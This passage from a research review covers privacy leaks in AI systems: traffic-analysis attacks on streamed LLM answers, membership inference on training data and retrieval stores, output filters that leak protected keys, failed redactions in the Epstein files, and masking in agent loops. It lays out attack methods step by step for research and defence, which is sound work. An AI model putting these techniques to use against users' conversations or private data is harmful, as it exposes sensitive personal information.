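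The attack is now mostly obsolete. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that several providers have changed how they send tokens, which makes the attack ineffective.

### Detecting a single topic

Finding out whether someone has asked about a particular topic is easier, because there are only two possible answers. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this on 28 models from major providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to every model 100 times. For comparison, they used 11,716 assorted questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering answers from the size and timing of the encrypted messages, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that were left out of training.

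McDonald and Bar Or gave each attack a single score for finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms. A perfect attack would score 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, 82% to 84% on Google's Gemini models, and 71% to 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

These tests contained far more questions about money laundering than real traffic would. If only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic, a classifier that catches all of those but also flags 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct detection. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this one-in-10,000 ratio and report that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

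The test was too small to support such a strong conclusion. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% if the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce that drop. A classifier that raised no false alarms in 2,300 questions could still raise one in every 800 questions in real traffic, and then fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

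The choice of questions also makes the task easier than real surveillance. The classifiers learned to separate answers to essentially one question from answers about rainbows, coding courses and job screening. The experiment doesn't show whether they could distinguish answers about money laundering from answers about tax evasion. *SkillWatermark* notes that such attacks depend on whether the user's prompt resembles those in the training data.

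### Padding, batching and filler

Providers can disguise the size and timing of their messages in three main ways. Padding adds a random amount of meaningless text to each message. Batching sends several tokens together, which hides their individual lengths. Filler adds fake messages among the real ones.

McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defences on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect. They tested padding as Microsoft had deployed it and simulated the other two defences using recorded traffic.

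| Defence | Attack's score before | Attack's score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages in a changed format |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Filler messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

The scores remain high, but they come from tests where the target topic was common. When the topic is rare, even a small increase in false alarms can make the attack useless. McDonald and Bar Or judged that Microsoft's padding probably removed the practical risk from current techniques, though better techniques might bring the risk back.

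For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk. Some providers were already batching, with mixed results. The attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about four tokens at a time, and 91% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six.

Cloudflare, which hosts AI models for other companies, added padding after Weiss and colleagues' attack in 2024. McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers of all 28 models in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed defences that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

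Overly simple timing defences can create new clues. If a server holds back the first token while the model keeps generating, the next few tokens accumulate and go out together in a telltale burst. *Mirage* (2026) describes this problem in a defence against a different timing leak and solves it by delaying the whole stream instead of just its start.

### Where the defences stop

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looked for defences in products that other companies build on the large providers' models. The researchers found both padding and batching in the providers' own chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and did not attack those. But a medical or legal app typically gets its answers from a provider and uses standard chat software to send the tokens on to the user one at a time. The leak therefore reappears between the app and its user even if the provider pads everything it sends,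 and a laboratory test of the provider's padding would not have detected it.

The researchers attacked six set-ups, including DeepSeek's chatbot, OpenAI's API for GPT-4o, and a chat page they built on a GPT model. Their medical questions asked which of several diseases fitted a patient's symptoms, and their legal questions concerned clauses from contracts. With ten possible topics in each field, a classifier identified the right one 73% to 98% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. With 100 kinds of legal clause, it was still right 92% of the time on the GPT chat page and 80% on the API.

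Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover the text of both the question and the answer:

1. The attacker sends the same app thousands of similar questions and records the answers and the encrypted traffic.
2. Given a victim's traffic, a search model finds the recorded conversations whose traffic is most similar.
3. A language model on the attacker's computer writes an answer on the same subject, using only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's traffic.
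4. A second language model guesses the question. The attacker sends the guesses to the app, keeps the one whose traffic fits best, and repeats the process up to three times.

The attack required about $55 in fees and 150 hours of computing on graphics processors for 1,200 conversations. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, counting an attempt as successful if the recovered text was at least 50% similar to the original.

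This success rate is weak evidence of recovery, because the recorded conversations from step 2 were already very similar to the victim's. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the retrieved medical questions averaged 0.94 before the attacker reconstructed anything, and the final guesses averaged between 0.94 and 0.96. The medical questions all had similar structures, so any of them would have resembled the victim's.

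The legal answers are better evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' character-by-character comparison, the retrieved answers scored 0.42 on average, while the reconstructed ones scored between 0.49 and 0.94, depending on the set-up. Scores for the legal questions, which were compared by meaning, improved much less, from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. The traffic comes from the answer, so the attacker can only infer the question indirectly. Reconstruction also worked less well for longer answers and for conversations unlike any that the attacker had recorded.

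The same study simulated stronger defences. With padding, the classifier could use only the number of tokens that arrived together. It then did no better than random guessing on GPT-4o, but it still identified the topic 54% to 73% of the time on DeepSeek's services, because DeepSeek's models predict several tokens at once and the number sent together varies with the text. Adding small amounts of filler usually made little difference, but adding one fake message for every real one reduced accuracy to between 12% and 39%.

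### Measurements from 2026

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to ten open models, 100 times each. The prompts fell into six categories, such as code generation and summarization. For each model, they trained a classifier on the answers to 48 of the prompts and tested it on the answers to the other 12. Using only the encrypted traffic, it identified the correct category 67% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing.

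The classifier was still right 59% of the time without any direct information about message sizes, and 60% of the time without timing. Size and timing each partly make up for the loss of the other, so a provider that disguises only one leaves much of the leak in place.

Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, without any commercial provider's defences, and every prompt belonged to one of the six categories, so their results can't establish how much ChatGPT or Claude leaks now. Finding out would require repeating the Whisper Leak tests on the providers that have deployed fixes, with many more background questions. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

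The study also covered teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, fixing software bugs and analysing contracts. An eavesdropper who saw all the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model could identify the kind of task 85% to 86% of the time, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. With the traffic of only one agent, the eavesdropper was right 67% to 78% of the time. From the timing of the agents' requests and answers alone, without the amount of data, the eavesdropper could still identify the kind of task 54% to 59% of the time.

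## Evidence that blocked answers reveal what is blocked

Some output filters compare a model's answer with a stored copy of the protected text and block the answer if it matches. Because blocking depends on the protected text, a block can in theory be as informative as an answer. Most experiments on this question concern membership inference, where an observer who already has a text tries to find out whether it is in a model's training data or in a private collection.

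Just knowing that a person's data was used to train a model can reveal something sensitive about them. If a company trained a model on letters from a dialysis clinic's patients, anyone who can show that Ruth Calder's letter was among them learns that she is a patient there.

### The membership game

Researchers treat membership inference as a game. A referee picks a text and flips a coin to decide whether to include it in the training data, which would make it a member. The attacker then examines the text and the trained model and scores how likely the text is to be a member. The attacker chooses a cut-off and flags every text that scores above it.

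The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. A lower cut-off raises both. Researchers compare attacks across all cut-offs using the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The coin flip makes members as common as non-members, but most texts a real attacker might ask about were never in the training data. Most alarms can then be false, as in the search for a rare topic in encrypted traffic. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate texts are members, an attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% will raise alarms that are correct only about 6% of the time. An attack that finds 10% of members but flags only 0.1% of non-members is right about half the time. The second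 attack finds fewer members but is more dangerous to the people it identifies.

In earlier tests of LiRA, one of the strongest known membership inference attacks, nearly all the records it flagged as training data were flagged correctly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that this share fell substantially when training data made up a realistically small proportion of the records tested and the models were trained with standard precautions against memorization.

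### A filter that proves absence

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, and some products have a filter to prevent this. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a filter can reveal information about the training data. Suppose an exact filter blocks every run of 20 tokens that occurs in the data. If the model writes a 20-token passage and the filter lets it through, the passage is certain not to be in the data.

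Proving that a passage was in the data is harder, since a model may not write it only because other words were more likely. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, let users turn its filter off, so an attacker could compare answers with and without the filter to tell whether it had blocked the passage. If the filter can't be turned off, an attacker can instead make a request that would lead almost any capable model to write the passage. If the passage doesn't appear, the filter probably blocked it. Both methods reveal what is in the filter's copy of the data, so information can leak even if the model memorized nothing.

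The researchers tried this on Copilot, using code from tqdm, a popular programming library whose public history records the date of each change. The results for older code contained some errors, probably because Copilot's filter seemed to block approximate as well as exact matches. But even with the filter on, Copilot could write the code from every sampled change made after October 2021. The researchers concluded that GitHub had probably last collected training data that month, which was also the cut-off for other OpenAI models of the time.

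A second experiment tested whether an attacker could reconstruct text on a filter's list, as well as detect that it was there. The researchers built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, and added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's list of training text. The models had not been trained on the keys, but the attack still recovered about 90% of them, starting only from the standard line that opens such files. The success rate was nearly the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which is consistent with the leak coming from the filter.

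Such a key is far too long to guess whole, but the attacker could use the filter's behaviour to check one short piece at a time. A four-digit code, for example, takes at most 40 tries instead of 10,000 if each digit can be checked separately. The attack still needed about 340,000 requests per key, so a limit on requests would slow it greatly. The test also used a simulated filter, and the attacker knew how it worked.

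Training a model with differential privacy doesn't prevent this leak, because the filter checks every answer against the original data. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a similar failure in a program that removes near-duplicate images before training. After an attacker planted 256 near-copies of one image, training with a nominal ε of 1 had a true ε of at least 7.5.

Filters that block suspicious requests can reveal what other users have sent. Some defences for image classifiers store everyone's requests and reject any new image that closely resembles an earlier one, because certain attacks involve sending many similar images. In one test, researchers submitted 1,000 images already sent by simulated users and 1,000 new ones. The rejections correctly showed which of the 2,000 images had been sent before.

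Copilot's filter was the only widely deployed one the researchers knew of that checked answers against a whole training set. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on Copilot or a similar test of another product, so it isn't publicly known whether changes to deployed filters since 2023 have reduced the leak.

### What a model reveals without a filter

Without a filter, an attacker has to rely on the model assigning slightly higher probability to its training text than to other text. Early tests suggested that this worked well, but many of them were unsound. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members of the training data and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Articles from 2023 mention different people and events, so an attack can score well by recognising how old a text is.

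*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how badly this misled researchers. In an earlier study, a simple classifier that counted words, without using the language model, found 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed on the benchmark. Other benchmarks used texts that developers had held back from training, but even these can differ from the members. If researchers remove held-back texts that resemble the training data, the remaining texts are unusual in ways a word-counting classifier can sometimes detect.

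Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using models whose developers had published the training data, the random order in which it was used, and copies of the model saved during training. Texts that a saved copy had already trained on counted as members, and texts still to come counted as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups differed only by chance. Classifiers that did not use the model scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Six published attacks did no better, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.51 on the Pythia models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

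Larger models leak somewhat more. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, after matching members and non-members of the training data for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, among the oldest and simplest, compares how poorly the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. Average scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed at 32 billion.

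Most of the success came from three sets of purpose-built maths problems, on which the more effective attacks averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. On two sets of real users' chatbot conversations, which are closer to the texts that privacy law protects, they averaged 0.62 and 0.50. How often a text appeared in training did not explain the difference.

When Shi and colleagues then undid the matching, one attack's AUC rose by 0.42 and another's fell by 0.31 on one collection of web pages about mathematics. Mismatched test sets can therefore hide a leak or make one appear where there is none, so correcting the old results by a fixed amount wouldn't work.

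These attacks use fairly little compute, so a low score might only mean that nobody had tried a strong enough attack. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one that uses much more compute in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on different random halves of their data. For any text, they could then compare models that had trained on it with models that had not, and see which group the target model resembled.

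Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeated passes through the training data raised the AUC substantially, for one model from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. Verdicts on individual texts were also unstable, varying with chance factors such as the order of the training data. For many texts that were in the training data, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%.

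In this study, the attack could also identify training texts that could not be reconstructed. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, but Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of those 713 with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. In the GPT-Neo experiment, by contrast, the filter allowed near-perfect membership inference, which was enough to rebuild whole keys.

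*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that testing a whole dataset is much easier than testing one text because weak signals add up. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.55 means that members score on average 0.18 standard deviations higher than non-members. That difference is too small to judge one letter, but averaging over 1,000 letters reduces the random variation to about 0.03 standard deviations, which makes the difference obvious. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a company trained on its archive, even if it can't show this for any one article.

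### Private document stores

Many assistants answer questions from a private collection, such as a hospital's records or a company's manuals. In this design, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds the stored documents most similar to the user's question and puts them in the model's context window. Membership inference is easier on such a collection than on training data, because the context window contains the documents' full text when the model answers.

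*Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) describes the simplest attack, which is to quote a text and ask whether it appears in the context. *E-MIA* (2026) notes that systems tend to detect or refuse such questions because they are conspicuous.

*Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2024) describes an attack that uses redaction to test whether a document is in a system's store. Unlike the attackers in the experiments on restoring masked words, this attacker already has the whole document. The attacker masks some of its words and asks the system to fill them in. If the document is in the store, the search will probably find it and the model can copy out the answers. If it isn't, the model has to guess.

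When GPT-4o mini answered questions from a collection of patient-doctor conversations, the system filled in about 90% of the masked words for stored documents and 20% for others. The AUC was 0.88 on this collection and 0.86 and 0.90 on two others. Masking random words instead lowered the AUC for the medical conversations to 0.68, because a model can often guess an ordinary word without the document.

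Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced the masks with 30 yes-or-no questions about the document's contents. The attacker knows the right answers and scores the system's replies:

score = (correct answers − λ × replies of "I don't know") ÷ number of questions

The weight λ sets the penalty for a reply of "I don't know". Naseh and colleagues consider this reply stronger evidence that the document is absent than a wrong answer, because a system that had found the document could have answered. So a system that replies "I don't know" instead of guessing also helps the attacker.

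The comparison of the two attacks used three collections of medical and scientific papers and four small models. Each collection had 1,000 stored documents and 1,000 others. The ranges cover all twelve combinations of collection and model.

| False positive rate | Stored documents found by filling masks | Stored documents found by asking questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7–70% | 7–83% |
| 1% | 14–80% | 26–91% |
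| 5% | 38–86% | 51–99.8% |

One combination illustrates why the AUC isn't enough. When the researchers put questions to Llama 3.1 8B about a collection of COVID-19 papers, the AUC was 0.93, which sounds close to perfect. The attack found 51% of stored documents at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 7% at 0.5%. (The lowest rate allows just five false alarms among 1,000 documents, so these figures are rough.)

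Both attacks require the attacker to have the candidate document, or at least know its contents in detail. This limits who can use them, but a company could still check whether a journalist's archive contains its leaked memo. The question-based tests used published papers, and many of the failures occurred because the model could answer without the document. That should happen less often with private records, so that attack might work better on them.

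Blocking suspicious requests is only a partial defence. Two detectors flagged more than 90% of requests to fill in masked words and hardly any ordinary questions, but attackers have many other options. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) lists a dozen attacks on document stores, including one that compares the answers given with document search on and off.

### A filter that knows what it may release

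In the best counter-evidence, a filter removed nearly all of the disclosures that the researchers measured. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented users of an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. Each user has a secret that no single conversation reveals. In one case, one conversation explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a repayment plan for rent arrears, and others link the user to it and give the next payment date. The user later asks for a message to a letting office about changing the payment date, and the message doesn't need to mention the arrears.

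A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote three answers for each user with each of six memory systems. Depending on the system, it stated the full secret in at least two of the three answers for 6% to 14% of users. An instruction to protect privacy lowered this share only from 13.9% to 13.2% with one memory system. With another, the share fell from 11.1% to 5.9%, but refusals nearly doubled.

The filter was a larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra. For each answer, it received the task, the recipient, and a statement of what that recipient was entitled to know, but not the secret. It could leave the answer unchanged, delete parts of it, or replace it with a refusal if nothing useful would remain. Across the six memory systems, the number of answers that stated the full secret fell from 546 to 5.

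On the 204 tasks that only required certain content, the average refusal rate, including partial refusals, rose from 10.4% to 13.3%. Completion of these tasks fell from 13.6% to 12.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance. On the other 84 tasks, which also required the answer to omit unrelated personal details, completion rose from 21% to 55%.

The result shows that a filter can be effective when somebody has spelled out what it may release. An operator who can't foresee every task and recipient may not be able to do this. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the three judges that graded the answers, although at least two had to agree. The 99% counts only answers that state the whole secret, so it doesn't measure what a recipient could work out from a refusal or from an answer with parts deleted.

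### Whether those refusals inform an observer

MemJoin's filter never received the secret directly, but it read draft answers that sometimes contained it. Its decisions could depend on the secret, so its refusals could leak information in the same way as an auditor's.

The average effect could be small. Suppose refusal rates were 13.3% for users with a secret and 10.4% for users without one. A single refusal would then raise an observer's estimate that the user has a secret from 50% to only 56%. But the filter might still refuse some requests only when there is a secret, and an observer who can choose the request would look for those.

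The published figures can't settle the question, because MemJoin has no comparison group of users with similar histories but no secret. It does have a control in which the model received no history. Refusals in that control fell slightly after filtering, from 53.1% to 51.5%, while they rose with all six memory systems. This is consistent with the filter's extra refusals depending on private material, but the control is a poor comparison because the model often lacked the information to do the task without a history.

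*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) seems to report the closest published test, in which two of three models refused more often when a request contained part of the secret they were protecting. No published study appears to have tested this with a separate filter like MemJoin's. Researchers would need to compare how often the filter refuses or deletes something in pairs of histories that differ only in the secret. Even if the two rates matched, the answers that got through could still leak information about the secret. Fairoze and colleagues found that a model's harmless answers can do this even without a filter.

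## Case reports of failed redaction

A case report describes one real failure, usually one that an outsider noticed in published documents. It can show that the failure happened, and often how, but not how common such failures are, because nobody counts the redactions that worked. Readers also notice an exposed name far more easily than a harmless sentence that someone hid by mistake, so most public cases involve exposed information.

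The largest recent case is the US Justice Department's release of its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in custody in 2019. The Epstein Files Transparency Act became law on 19 November 2025 and gave the department 30 days to publish nearly everything it held. The department could redact details that identified victims, but could not redact material just because it was embarrassing or politically sensitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress dated 30 January, reports a total release of nearly 3.5 million pages and more than 500 reviewers.

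### Text left under a black box

In December 2025, readers of the Epstein files released by the US Justice Department found that they could recover some blacked-out text by copying it into another document. The Washington Times (2025) gave an example from a civil suit against two executors of Epstein's estate, in which a black box covered an allegation about payments to witnesses. The department replied that the redactions dated from the original court cases and that it had reproduced the documents as it held them. The newspaper reported that it was unclear how many redactions readers could reverse.

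The department explained where the fault began, but it still published the files. It confirmed in its January letter that redactions already on documents when they arrived were left in place. A reviewer who assumed an existing black box was a finished redaction would have had little reason to test it.

*Dangers of digital redaction in the age of AI* (Gardner, 2026) describes an Australian case from August 2026, *Yeates v Swire Shipping*. Timothy Yeates, who was representing himself, could read hidden text in digital documents he received during the litigation. He told the court registrar that the redactions seemed poorly done and asked for complete copies. The other side's lawyers said the text was legally privileged and asked the court to halt the case permanently, arguing that a fair trial was no longer possible.

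Redaction can fail in the same way on paper. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, Sony revealed confidential details of its PlayStation business in 2023 because someone had redacted a document with a black marker pen.

A file can also contain a second copy of the hidden text in another form. Email programs convert an attachment into a long run of letters and digits before sending it. The department left such runs in the emails it published, where they would have looked like gibberish to a reviewer. NeoSmart's *Recreating uncensored Epstein PDFs from raw encoded attachments* describes how to turn them back into the original PDFs.

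### Missed names

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), a memo to reviewers dated 4 January, helps explain how a name could be left unredacted. The review software highlighted names from a confidential list of victims, but the department warned that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and did not work in Excel files or images. The list also left out several pseudonyms that witnesses had used at the trial of Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, because these were very common first names. Reviewers had to decide from context whether a given "Kate" was the witness.

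Some Epstein survivors who had wanted to stay anonymous had their names published, the National Security Archive notes. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reports on a California lawsuit over the identifying details of more than 100 survivors. The plaintiffs say that the Department of Justice published these details and that Google and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, continue to republish them. All three defendants have asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the disclosure wasn't wilful.

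Other exposures may have resulted from the redaction rules themselves. NeoSmart criticizes the department for leaving login details visible, which let Reddit users get into Epstein's account. The January protocol told reviewers to hide only Epstein's Social Security number and phone numbers among his personal details, so leaving Epstein's password visible would have complied with it.

### Copies redacted differently

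Several offices had shared files over the years, so copies of the same document could go to different reviewers. The U.S. Department of Justice told Congress that inconsistencies in the redactions were likely to remain. A reader who finds two inconsistently redacted copies can compare them and recover text that was redacted in only one.

The risk grows with the number of copies. Suppose, hypothetically, that each reviewer independently misses a certain name 2% of the time. If the name appears in 20 copies, the chance that at least one exposes it is 33%. The real reviewers' mistakes weren't independent, because they all relied on the same highlighting, which would miss the same misspelling in every copy.

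The department also changed its list during the review. Victims' lawyers supplied more names, so a document reviewed early could show a name that later documents hid. The department later stopped hiding the names of some people it had first treated as victims. Anyone who finds the same passage in an early and a late copy can recover the hidden name and learn that the department once thought this person might be a victim.

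A second team of 40 lawyers checked a sample of the files and reported common errors to the first reviewers. Sampling is a good way to find errors a reviewer repeats, but it catches a single missed name only if the file containing it is in the sample. For material covered by a New York court order, lawyers also reviewed every document in which a search found a known victim's name. That would catch isolated misses, though not necessarily misspelled names.

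Withdrawing a file can create another mismatched pair. In December the department took several files off its website for further redaction. If it later posts corrected versions, anyone who saved the earlier ones can compare them and find exactly what the department wanted to hide.

### Identity clear from context

Besides names, the protocol required reviewers to hide victims' employers and any television shows or films they had appeared in, and to consider hiding their relatives' names and where and when they had gone to school. If the context suggested that someone not on the list was a victim, the reviewer had to report it. The rules were sensible, but they required hundreds of people to guess which details would let a former classmate identify a victim. Each reviewer also saw only a fraction of the files. Researchers identified people in Swiss court rulings by combining details from several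 news reports, and a reader of the Epstein files can likewise combine documents that no single reviewer saw together.

A black box over a name can itself be a clue about the person. In December the department posted a statement by Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, that it was not redacting the names of "individuals or politicians unless they are a victim", which implies that every redacted name is a victim's. But the protocol also required reviewers to hide the names of most government employees, confidential sources, and victims' relatives and associates, so a box is weaker evidence that someone is a victim than Blanche's statement suggests.

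The department used a blanket rule for photographs. Reviewers couldn't tell from a picture who was a victim, so they covered the face of every woman except Maxwell and well-known public figures. A covered face therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the woman was a victim. Like an auditor that ignores the true answer, the rule hides a great deal that is harmless. NeoSmart objects that covering the faces of random women makes people in the pictures look guiltier than they are.

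### What the department may have wrongly hidden

Over-redaction usually comes to light only if someone can force the publisher to explain its redactions. Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist, sued Blanche, by then acting attorney general, in April 2026. The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) lists improper redactions and missing records among her complaints. CBS News' *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why* reports that the judge told the department to release several files without redactions or explain why it couldn't. The department declined and defended its redactions, according to ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026). At the end of July, the judge was still reviewing whether the department had redacted the files properly, according to Scripps News' *Judge reviewing whether DOJ over-redacted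 Epstein documents* (2026).

One redaction appears to break the department's own rules. Phang pointed to a document in which somebody had blacked out Epstein's email address, which the protocol explicitly required reviewers to leave visible. The page alone doesn't show whether a reviewer applied the general rule on email addresses out of habit, a batch command hid every address at once, or the box was already there when the department received the document.

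The department also withheld whole documents because they were in foreign languages, saying that first-level reviewers could not practicably tell whether the law covered them. The judge rejected this explanation in September. In October an appeals court refused to pause the order to start reviewing the documents.

### Whether AI chose the redactions

In November 2026 the department named its review software in a declaration filed in Phang's lawsuit, and Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) identifies it as Everlaw, a document review platform with AI features. The declaration described a second round of reviews, and Phang highlighted instructions for applying redactions in batches and for changing or removing them. Raw Story calls the declaration sworn, but a trial lawyer quoted a week later in its *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration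 renders it 'worthless'* (2026) said the department's chief technology officer, who made it, had not sworn it under penalty of perjury.

Phang (2026) wrote on Substack that Blanche had admitted using AI software "to redact & withhold documents". The declaration, as Raw Story reports it, supports the narrower claim that the department reviewed the files on a platform that offers generative AI. Raw Story found it unclear whether the reviewers had used those features on the excerpts Phang discussed.

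The department's other documents don't settle the question either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the DOJ Everlaw Platform* (2026), approved on 9 January, describes a built-in AI assistant that picks out faces, places and keywords so that staff can search and organise evidence, and a function that learns from users' choices which documents to display first. So the department had AI tools available during the review. But under the protocol, reviewers mark redactions themselves with the platform's redaction tool, and the letter to Congress repeatedly describes the work as manual. The only automatic help the protocol describes is the highlighting, which needs only a list of names. A log of whether a person, a batch command or a model made each redaction would settle the question.

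Even if AI was involved in the known failures, that would not show that it caused them. Without AI, people can still put a black box over text that remains selectable, and 500 people can easily disagree about what to redact in the same email.

### AI and freedom of information requests

In *The US Government Plans To Use AI To Help Redact Documents*, Dent (2026) reported in September that the government intends to use AI on records requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and raised the concern that even more information might be withheld.

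Over-redaction is a plausible concern, since OpenAI's Privacy Filter seemed to redact too much in medical text in benchmark tests. Agencies also have a reason to accept this error. An exposed name can lead to a lawsuit and headlines, while a requester who receives an over-redacted page can't see what was hidden and may have to go to court to find out.

AI need not lead to more withholding, since an agency could also use it to look for redactions that have no legal basis. To find out whether the software hides too much or too little, people would have to check a random sample of both the hidden and the visible passages. The agency would also have to publish both error rates, because otherwise the public would learn mainly about the names that the software missed.

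### Badly masked answers from AI products

All of these failures occurred in documents that people released. Failures in an AI product's own answers are harder for outsiders to document. Millions of readers can download a badly redacted PDF and check it, but a chatbot's answer normally goes to one user. If the product withdraws the answer after displaying it, that user may have the only copy outside the company. A screenshot is easy to fake, and asking the same question again may produce a different answer. A small number of public cases would therefore be poor evidence that such failures are rare.

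The California lawsuit is the closest case here, but it alleges that xAI and Google republish details the department exposed, not that they tried to mask those details and failed. The case does illustrate that correcting the original document may not remove the information from services that have already copied it.

An answer that disappears from the screen is a worse leak than one that never appeared, because the user may have read it and its removal suggests which part of the conversation triggered the filter. Reliable evidence of such leaks would have to come from the operator's logs, or from researchers who record the full text as it streams and compare it with what remains on the screen.

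### Chatbot guesses at hidden text

In March 2024, Schneier on Security drew attention to early results from a language model that guessed redacted words from the size of the redaction boxes. One reader noticed that each box in the example covered a single word and left the spaces visible, which made the words much easier to guess. Another warned that people would probably believe the model's answer, right or wrong, because the technology looks like magic.

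A language model can always replace a redacted name with one that fits the sentence, and a wrong name reads as smoothly as the right one. Even measuring the width of the gap often leaves hundreds of possible names, so a model that picks one is probably wrong, however confident it sounds. With the Epstein files, a wrong guess could publicly label a stranger as a victim or an accomplice.

Guesses can still be useful as leads to evidence. Maxwell Bland, who worked on the attack that uses those widths, commented under the post that a model's suggestions had in a number of cases helped his team find the original text, which they could then check against the measurements. He also cautioned that information in the prompt can push the model towards the answer the user expects.

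The Epstein files could be used to test whether a model can guess redacted text. Passages that a court might still order the Justice Department to uncover would be better for this than those readers recovered by copying and pasting, which have been public since December 2025 and which a newer model may have memorised. Researchers could publish the model's guesses and the exact prompts in advance, along with guesses from someone who had seen only a list of people often named in coverage of the case, and score both sets if the text is released.

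## What redacted text does to an agent's reasoning

Agents act on redacted text, so an agent that misunderstands a masked value may edit the wrong line of a file or email the wrong person. Its later steps then build on the mistake.

### A mask inside the loop

An agent works in a loop. A surrounding program carries out the actions the model selects, returns the results, and repeats this until the work is done (Joshi, 2026, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*). With masking, a program hides parts of each result before the agent receives it, and the agent chooses its next action based on what is left.

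OpenHands, a free toolkit for building programming agents, replaces passwords and keys with a constant mask, `<secret-hidden>`. According to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses a stored secret by writing its name in a command. The toolkit supplies the real value while the command runs, then masks that value wherever it appears in the output. This lets the agent log in to a service without reading the password.

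That is enough for an agent that only has to use the secret. Problems start when it has to compare, check or copy a hidden value.

Masks can also persist across sessions. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a memory log for programming agents that replaces recognisable credentials with [REDACTED] and a label for the kind of credential. Agents in later sessions read the masked notes. If the masking program crashes, the log stores the note unredacted, because the designers preferred to risk exposing a credential rather than lose the note.

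### One repair, three versions

Suppose a company's invoices are going to its technical contact, and someone asks an agent to send them to the billing contact instead. The agent opens a settings file with three lines:

`billing = ruth@northmill.example`
`technical = ana@northmill.example`
`invoices = ana@northmill.example`

| Placeholder | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Constant mask | `billing = [HIDDEN]`<br>`technical = [HIDDEN]`<br>`invoices = [HIDDEN]` |
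| Numbered tags | `billing = [EMAIL_1]`<br>`technical = [EMAIL_2]`<br>`invoices = [EMAIL_2]` |
| Surrogates | `billing = joan@hartwell.example`<br>`technical = paul@brightsea.example`<br>`invoices = paul@brightsea.example` |

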